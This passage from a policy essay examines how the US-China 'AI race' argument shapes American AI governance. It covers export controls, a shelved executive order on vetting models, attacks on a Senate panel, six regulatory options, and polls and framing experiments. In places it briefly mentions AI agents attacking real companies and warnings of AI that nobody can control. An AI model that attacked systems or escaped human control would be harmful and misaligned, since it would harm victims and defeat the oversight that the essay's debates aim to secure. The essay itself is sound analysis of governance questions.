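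The race argument also lets companies present a private interest as a public one. Nvidia wants to sell chips and publishers want license fees, but neither goal would persuade a senator from a state without chip designers or publishers. If chip sales or paid licenses help America beat China, every senator has a reason to care. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of academic and policy writing, reports that critics complain that talk of an AI cold war promotes commercial interests. Appeals to small companies serve a similar purpose. The study of the Senate hearings notes that Sam Altman used a story about small businesses to connect American values to unrestrained AI development, although the largest technology companies often buy AI startups or hire away their founders.

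Finally, people who reject the race frame may be accused of helping China. After Senator Bernie Sanders's spring 2026 panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Transformer reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In May, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) suggested that Beijing was working through Sanders.

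In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*, the international relations scholars Krebs and Jackson argue that political rhetoric often succeeds by coercion, without persuading anyone, when it leaves opponents with no reply that the audience will accept. A senator who doubts that there is an AI race may still find it safer to say "I want to win too, and my bill will help" than to explain that doubt in a thirty-second answer.

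Accepting the race frame only partly protects a proposal from the charge that it helps China. Amodei's September essay limited any slowdown to what America's lead would allow, but four days later the British site UnHerd published a reply headlined *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy (2026) argued that the race could be won either by owning the open-weight models that everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatened both.

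The frame can also hurt the companies that promote it. If AI is a weapon in a contest between countries, officials may want to control the models as well as the chips. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the order on June 30, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech.

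### Telling sincere from opportunistic use

Speakers use the race argument sincerely if fear of China is part of why they support a policy, and opportunistically if they would want the policy anyway and mention China because it helps their case. Many people do some of both. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. AI companies know things about their models that officials struggle to check, so their motives are worth examining.

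The best evidence of sincerity is a position that costs the speaker money. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies meant "forgoing significant short-term revenue" to avoid helping the Chinese military and intelligence services. A company that cared only about sales would probably have kept those customers. But Amodei gave no figure for the loss in that statement, and Anthropic could afford it, since he wrote that its annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. He also mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, and a military supplier has its own reasons to avoid Chinese customers. The decision is therefore moderate evidence of sincerity.

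A position that serves someone's financial interest is much weaker evidence about their sincerity than one that goes against it. Huang has argued for policies that would let Nvidia sell more, but someone who honestly believed that America wins by spreading its chips would argue for the same policies. Belief and profit could be told apart as motives only where they conflict, such as over a sale that would raise Nvidia's revenue but clearly help Huawei.

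Another test is whether speakers who believe a short lead over China is decisive say so even when it is inconvenient. Zuckerberg failed this test in 2026 when he called a two-month lead incredibly valuable in the same essay that defended giving everyone Meta's best model weights. Senator Josh Hawley did better, since he was as willing to restrict AI companies' use of copyrighted work as their trade with China. But he sells no AI, so neither position cost him revenue.

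Financial interests can be a misleading guide to motives. Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund gives him an interest in others believing his forecast about AI, but someone who stakes a career on a forecast probably believes it. Amodei's call for a slowdown is just as hard to interpret. Karpf noted that it came after two profitable quarters in a row for Anthropic, and a slowdown could slow such a company's growth or protect its position.

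Private documents would be better evidence than any of this. Emails from 2017 could show where Altman had heard of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and whether he was misinformed or making a sales pitch. Court cases such as *Buist* may eventually produce similar documents about the slowdown.

Sincerity has no bearing on whether an argument is right. Huang could be selling chips for profit and still be correct about Huawei.

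### Where the argument worked

Gilad Abiri wrote in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that treating AI leadership as a matter of national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation," but the argument has had more mixed results since then.

The race argument came closest to deciding policy on chip exports to China, although trade bargaining explains some of the later reversals. Trump's reasons for rejecting a slowdown included the race and his doubts about AI's dangers.

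In several disputes, opponents answered the race argument on its own terms, as Khan and Wu did on antitrust and Amodei did on slowing down. Parrack (2026), of the research organization Forethought, takes Amodei's answer further in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, more computing power means more AI researchers running more experiments, and more AI workers for the economy and, if needed, the military. Parrack concludes that a country with that advantage can slow its research for a while and still be ahead.

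This is a stronger case than one based on a lead of months, because a rival can close that lead by copying a model but cannot copy chips. It depends on the export controls holding, and Parrack takes seriously the objection that they might not. Another objection is that Beijing might pool all of China's chips while American companies keep theirs separate. The gap between individual companies is also smaller than nine to one, with OpenAI holding a fivefold advantage over ByteDance's main AI team.

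Elsewhere, decision-makers mostly ignored the argument. Judge Mehta did not mention China in the introduction to his Google ruling. The Republican holdouts on the state-law moratorium and the neighbors of data centers had other concerns.

The difference is probably due to who was deciding. Presidents and their advisers are responsible for relations with China, so an argument about China bears directly on their job. A judge needs a legal basis for a ruling, and voters on a local ballot measure are deciding about their own town. The antitrust bills of 2021 and 2022 fit this explanation less well, since Congress let them die and the race was only one of several arguments against them.

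### The reading in Chinese state media

Two days after Amodei published his September essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan observed that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal post as if it were White House policy.

The Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, then applied this reading to the whole American debate. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts said both the laboratory heads who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused aimed to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, attributed the call for a slowdown to anxiety over a shrinking lead. He predicted no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down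 while they keep running." Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

The paper accurately describes Amodei's position on chip controls and House Speaker Mike Johnson's opposition to a moratorium. American critics made a related point without prompting from Beijing. The Internet Governance Project noted that a July letter signed by 1,324 employees of AI companies had asked for an international effort to pace AI, which would need China's cooperation, while Anthropic wanted to deny China chips. The group wrote that it was "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance". That is too strong, since governments have often negotiated with countries they were also sanctioning, but the two positions are in tension.

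The claim that both sides have the same motive is much weaker. Sanders wants to work with Beijing, David Sacks has favored selling China chips, and the White House announced steps toward a hotline with China that same month. Ma's prediction has also held up poorly, because Anthropic later delayed training its next model, though only briefly.

The Global Times therefore deserves little weight on American motives. Its editors choose experts who support the government's position, and such an article would be unlikely to include a Chinese researcher who found Amodei's fears reasonable. The paper also condemns zero-sum thinking while comparing how far each country has advanced. Qi cited one of the smallest available estimates of the gap between the two countries' best models, which came from Stanford.

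The articles are much better evidence of how Beijing wants the American debate to look, and they probably reflect how some officials there see it. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Xin Qiang of Fudan University said that AI governance should not be used to lock in existing advantages. A Chinese official could make the same objection to Amodei's offer to slow down only as far as the American lead allows, even if Amodei is sincere about safety.

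## Whether the frame narrows the options for managing advanced AI risk

Groups that share the race argument still disagree on almost every policy, but some policies may never get a fair hearing. A frame narrows the options when it makes some seem unreasonable before anyone has weighed their merits. The options most at risk are those that would slow or limit the most advanced AI, because the race argument makes protecting speed the priority.

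Six options for managing the risks of advanced AI recur in the American debate. Licensing requires a company to get government approval before it releases a powerful model. Liability makes companies pay for the harm their models cause. Compute limits cap the computing power that developers may use or build. A pause stops development for a time, a treaty commits several governments to common limits, and a ban forbids some kinds of AI, such as superintelligence.

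### What would count as narrowing

Any of three patterns would be evidence that the race frame narrows the options. Officials might reject an option because of the race without asking what it would prevent or what its downsides would be. Supporters might have to explain how an option helps America win before anyone will listen. A politician who proposes an option might lose credibility with colleagues who see it as soft on China.

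Mentioning China does not in itself narrow the options. If only American laboratories stopped work for a year, Chinese ones might overtake them, which is a good reason to doubt a pause by America alone. The frame more clearly narrows the options when people apply that objection to a version of the policy it does not fit, for example by refusing even to discuss a pause that would bind both countries because they worry China would keep going.

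### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Gilad Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the most developed argument that the frame narrows policy options. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has an unassailable lead in AI. On this view, each month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could by reducing risk. Abiri argues that this plan makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation, and speed brings security.

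To assess whether a lead lasts, Abiri cites a ranking in which users vote on models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies had about ten times as much computing power and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Measured in months, the lead has been much steadier, but a lead of several months could still be overcome.

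Abiri's best example on whether rules slow innovation is American drug approval. In 1992, Congress began reforming how the Food and Drug Administration reviews new drugs, and the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. Abiri accepts that clumsy rules do harm, citing research that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

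The drug example shows that regulators can speed up approval, but not that US AI companies could wait for it without losing their lead. A wait of 9.9 months is longer than the eight months by which US government testers judged DeepSeek's best model to trail in spring 2026. But Chinese companies face delays too. Beijing's security review held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months.

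Abiri argues that hurried releases undermine security because they soon give adversaries the same dangerous abilities and remove the checks that would limit the damage. Abiri expects cyberattacks and disinformation first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. The hacking of South Korean banks in autumn 2026 fits the warning about cyberattacks, but the attacker used a Chinese model that American rules would not have covered.

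These points are strong against anyone who cites the race as a reason to reject all regulation. They are weaker against Mike Johnson's argument that a moratorium would let China pull ahead, because that argument only requires that falling behind would be bad. A weak argument can also be common without having changed any policy.

Abiri's evidence that the race frame changed policy is mostly about international agreements. By Abiri's count, the only binding commitment in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both signed at a summit in Britain, is to meet again. Abiri attributes this to each power's fear that firm rules would restrain it more than its rival. But governments that distrust each other often begin with vague declarations, whatever the subject. Abiri also sees a narrower version of the same thinking in Beijing, where officials removed a blanket licensing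 requirement from the draft of their 2023 chatbot rules.

### The order that Trump postponed

On May 21, 2026, President Trump gave the race as his reason for setting aside an executive order on AI safety. The order would have let AI companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating it, and it followed the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support and that executives were already traveling to Washington for the signing when Trump called it off. "We're leading China," Trump told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that.

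Several people had lobbied against the order. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan. But he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice be a licensing system, and he worried that a later administration could make it mandatory, Kahn wrote, citing Politico. Musk publicly disputed having pressed the administration to shelve the order, PYMNTS reported. He and Zuckerberg run companies that build advanced models, so the vetting could have delayed their releases.

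Other explanations for the postponement have little to do with China. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Someone in the industry questioned why the Treasury would lead the search for security flaws in AI models. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also competing to run the testing. Semafor reported that the companies succeeded by appealing to officials who already wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council.

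The council's director, Kevin Hassett, had suggested a week earlier that the administration might review AI models much as the FDA reviews drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, criticized the idea, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Her objection was about the government's role in markets, not about beating China.

Trump signed a similar order on June 2, without a ceremony. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the order set up voluntary vetting and gave the government 30 days to review a model. Accounts differ on how much else had changed. *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) described it as narrower than the May version, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the two nearly identical.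 The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the signed order expressly disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing. The White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

America's position relative to China hardly changed in those twelve days, so concern about the lead cannot by itself explain both the postponement and the signing. The shorter review may have eased the worry about delay. The episode is good evidence that Trump found the race a convenient public reason, but weak evidence that it was the deciding reason.

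The administration was already controlling access to individual models. The White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which Kahn called "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Officials would not license models for safety but restricted them for national security, which suggests that a control is easier to adopt when it targets foreign rivals.

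### The attacks on the Sanders panel

On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol with two scientists from Western universities and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Xue, of Tsinghua University, chairs a government committee on AI governance. Zeng runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

Republicans attacked the event before it began. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina wrote that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI (Fox News, 2026). Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, said in a television interview that Sanders was a threat to national security, according to the news summary site Particle News. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders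 urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's cooperation plan a dangerous fantasy.

The critics had some reason for caution, since both guests had ties to a government committee and supported a larger role for the United Nations. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI, though he thought they were overstated. He objected to Americans discussing them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party.

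In the transcript published in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid a catastrophe. Xue said that uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitics had all made international efforts ineffective. He also called the idea of a US-China race "inaccurate" and suggested that the two countries could work together on safety research. The critics focused on who was speaking, though people can judge these claims on their merits whoever makes them.

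Despite the attacks, the subject was soon back on the agenda. The Wall Street Journal reported the following week that the two governments were considering official AI talks, and Transformer noted that Bessent would lead them. Sanders welcomed the news in a May 11 statement, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

When a senator proposed cooperating with China because the danger was shared, critics called the senator a security threat. At the May summit, Bessent was able to raise the idea of a safety protocol with China by saying America's lead made it possible. This contrast is the clearest example of an option that had to be justified in terms of the race to be heard, but it has other possible explanations. Governments have long preferred to negotiate from strength, and many people who would accept talks between governments object to a senator hosting Chinese experts.

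The attacks seem to have done Sanders little harm, since he later proposed a ban on superintelligence in September. A senator facing a closer election might have been more cautious. Responsible Statecraft called him the only prominent politician then asking for serious international cooperation on the risk. Other politicians may have been afraid to join him, or may have disagreed with him.

The frame may also hurt advocates of safety rules in China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said that line made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails, Transformer reported. This is one person's remark at second hand, and official Chinese statements since then do not suggest that those people lost the argument. According to ChinaTechNews'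 *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), Xi Jinping called for strong regulation at the 2026 conference, and China's ambassador to the UN called for global governance of AI that September. Beijing gives up little by making such speeches, though, so they are weak evidence of its policy.

### The six options compared

| Option | Dropped on race grounds? | Defended in race terms? | Cost to its sponsors |
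|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Partly, alongside dislike of regulation | Yes, as export controls on models | Small |
| Liability | No clear case | Seldom | None visible |
| Compute limits | Yes, for American companies | Yes, as chip controls on China | Ridicule from both parties |
| Pause | Yes, though partly on the merits | Yes, as slowing within the lead | Charges of helping China |
| Treaty | Partly, alongside worries about sovereignty | Yes, as a benefit of being ahead | Charges of disloyalty |
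| Ban | Partly, alongside worries about breadth | Seldom | Hard to separate from earlier attacks on Sanders |

Licensing has lost the most support among the companies. In May 2023, Sam Altman urged senators to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later, Ted Cruz asked him how much a heavy-handed approval process would hurt America in the race, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". By then, OpenAI had more rivals and more products to release, so its commercial interest had also changed. In 2026, Sacks argued that an "FDA for AI" could make the US lose the race to China (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*).

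The race argument has had little effect on liability as an option, probably because a lawsuit comes after the harm and doesn't delay a release. Sacks himself pointed to the companies' liability when he told them to slow down on their own. Josh Hawley, among the Senate's toughest critics of China, has introduced bills that would make AI companies easier to sue.

Compute limits are the best example of the race frame narrowing the options. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt new AI data centers until Congress passed broader rules. Sanders's office said the bill was meant to slow AI development. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the proposal "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge, Fox News reported. Yet limiting China's computing power has support in both parties.

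Warner could have rejected a moratorium on every data center only because it is a blunt measure. But more precise limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a single model, also have few supporters in Congress.

Some people who want AI to slow down still use the race argument against a pause. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that pausing would hand power to adversaries, and he made much the same argument in November 2026, when he was also proposing a slowdown.

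Others use the race to argue for slowing down. An analysis summarized by ChinaTechNews compared the United States to a speedboat and China to a water skier, because Chinese laboratories train their models partly on the outputs of American ones. According to the analysis, China would have to slow down if America did. That is true only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, and because Chinese laboratories also do their own research, they would probably slow by less than the Americans.

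Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He objected to giving up national authority, an objection he has also raised against climate and health agreements unrelated to the AI race. Later that month, the White House announced steps toward a hotline with China, so it did not object to every arrangement between the two countries.

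The evidence against narrowing is also substantial. Three states passed safety laws for frontier models, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state rules. In autumn 2026, a coordinated slowdown, a hotline and a ban on superintelligence were all on the national agenda. Few people in Washington would have discussed them seriously two years earlier, although the race argument was already common then. Either the frame never completely ruled out these options, or it lost some of its influence after AI agents attacked real companies. But reaching the agenda is weak evidence, because Washington had not adopted any binding limit on the speed of American development by early December.

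### Lobbying and ideology as explanations

Lobbying and dislike of regulation could have produced much the same policy without any talk of China. Cryptocurrency is the closest comparison. The Trump administration also loosened cryptocurrency rules, Sacks was the White House adviser on both subjects, and the cryptocurrency industry spent more on the 2026 elections than AI companies did. Politicians sometimes mentioned China when discussing cryptocurrency, but it was a much smaller part of their case. Congress has also held years of hearings on social media and passed few laws to regulate it, though there was no race to superintelligence to win. An administration that disliked rules and listened to technology investors would probably have rejected mandatory licensing anyway.

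People who share an ideology can also disagree about AI policy. Before Trump postponed the May order, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters signed a letter asking the government to test and approve powerful models before release. They belonged to the same political movement as the officials who wanted no licensing, and many were at least as hostile to China. If the race argument were as hard to resist as Abiri suggests, they should have been among the first to accept it.

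The frame's own effect should be easiest to see in people who favor strong rules but still reject an option because of China. Warner, for example, welcomed Trump's June order and criticized the administration for dismantling earlier safeguards, so dislike of regulation does not explain his opposition to the data center bill. But he also has a local reason to protect data centers, since northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of them. Amodei, another example, thinks AI could cause a catastrophe but still wants any slowdown to stop before China catches up. Anthropic's commercial interests could explain part of his position, though a company that wanted only to protect its business would have had little reason to call for waiting periods on its own models.

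The race frame therefore probably mattered less for licensing, which had powerful opponents anyway, than for a pause or limits on American computing power. On those two options, it seems to have influenced people who already took the danger seriously. This judgment is based on a few public figures, and nobody can observe how they would have acted if China had no AI industry.

### What voters say about the trade-off

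Officials might avoid an option because they expect voters to punish them for letting China win the AI race. Polls offer little support for this expectation, but the results depend heavily on whether a question mentions the downsides of being ahead.

Americans generally want their country to lead in AI when a question mentions no tradeoff. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from its standing national panel on June 22–28, found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too or not at all important. Leading was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people over 64 and 26% of those under 30. Only 12% thought America was more advanced than China, while 36% thought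 China was ahead and 33% were unsure, so many of the people who hear politicians promise to protect America's lead don't think it has one.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, in a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to whether the public sees AI as a contest America must win. That goes too far, because a 6 is closer to Pew's "somewhat important" than to a must-win race. RAND also did not ask respondents what they would give up for the US to lead.

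Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. The article gives no percentages, so it is unclear how large the majority was. In the firm's survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier, majorities also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's development. Voters seem to want both safety and an American lead, and to choose safety when they have to pick.

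Other polls point the same way:

- A Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, found that eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to manage risks, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.
- In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly fewer than half said that of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
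- Support for AI guardrails and copyright was more common than the belief that America must lead China in technology, Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported for Semafor. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups that wants protection from AI, commissioned the poll, and the article gives no sample size, so it deserves less weight.
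- The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones, Kahn reported.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against regulating AI, which experts from each side had reviewed, and then asked for a decision. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. But 79% still wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use, according to the program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). After hearing that restraint could give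 enemies the upper hand, 74% still wanted a treaty banning weapons that fire without human control. These questions covered hiring, banking and weapons, so they are weaker evidence of public views on licensing frontier models.

The stronger options also have public support, though less evenly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is close to what the laboratory heads had proposed that month. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported just before the midterms that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

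Voters can support a policy in a poll without caring enough to vote on it, so a politician may have more to fear from a hostile donor than from the 79%. The pollsters who found that voters reject the race argument's conclusion also had to use its premise in their questions. Asking people to choose between safety and the lead assumes that rules would make America lose the lead, which Abiri disputes.

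### Experiments on the race message

Polls show what people think, but only an experiment can show whether hearing about a race changes it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, ran an early one in 2018 and published it in 2019, as described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They first told all respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, while a control group read none:

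- One article said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- Another warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if it had to give up some advantages.

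In a survey of Americans, respondents on average weakly agreed that the US should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so support for one proposal barely predicted support for the other. Reading a nationalist article hardly changed respondents' views. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. An article with a similar warning from Hawking did not, so the effect may have been due to the speaker or to chance.

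The control group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment tested only whether a stronger message had an additional effect, not whether the race frame itself had one. The result fits the later polls, in which people want both a lead and restraint and do not see the two as conflicting until they have to choose.

A 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, a polling group associated with the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, found a larger effect. It asked voters about the pace of AI development, raised the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for letting Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%. The survey had no comparison group, so part of the rise may have come from people changing their answers because they thought they were expected to. After hearing about China, 50% still wanted limits on AI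 development.

Newer randomized experiments have mostly tested messages other than the race frame. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. Framing can therefore change what people want from AI policy, so the race frame plausibly could too, but the experiment did not test that.

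*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) reports a study in which people in seven countries chose between sets of AI rules with randomly varied features. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, although their politicians had warned for years against letting other countries set the standards.

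All of these studies tested members of the public, who heard a message once during a survey. The race argument would have to narrow the options of senators and White House officials, who hear it for years from colleagues, donors and witnesses.
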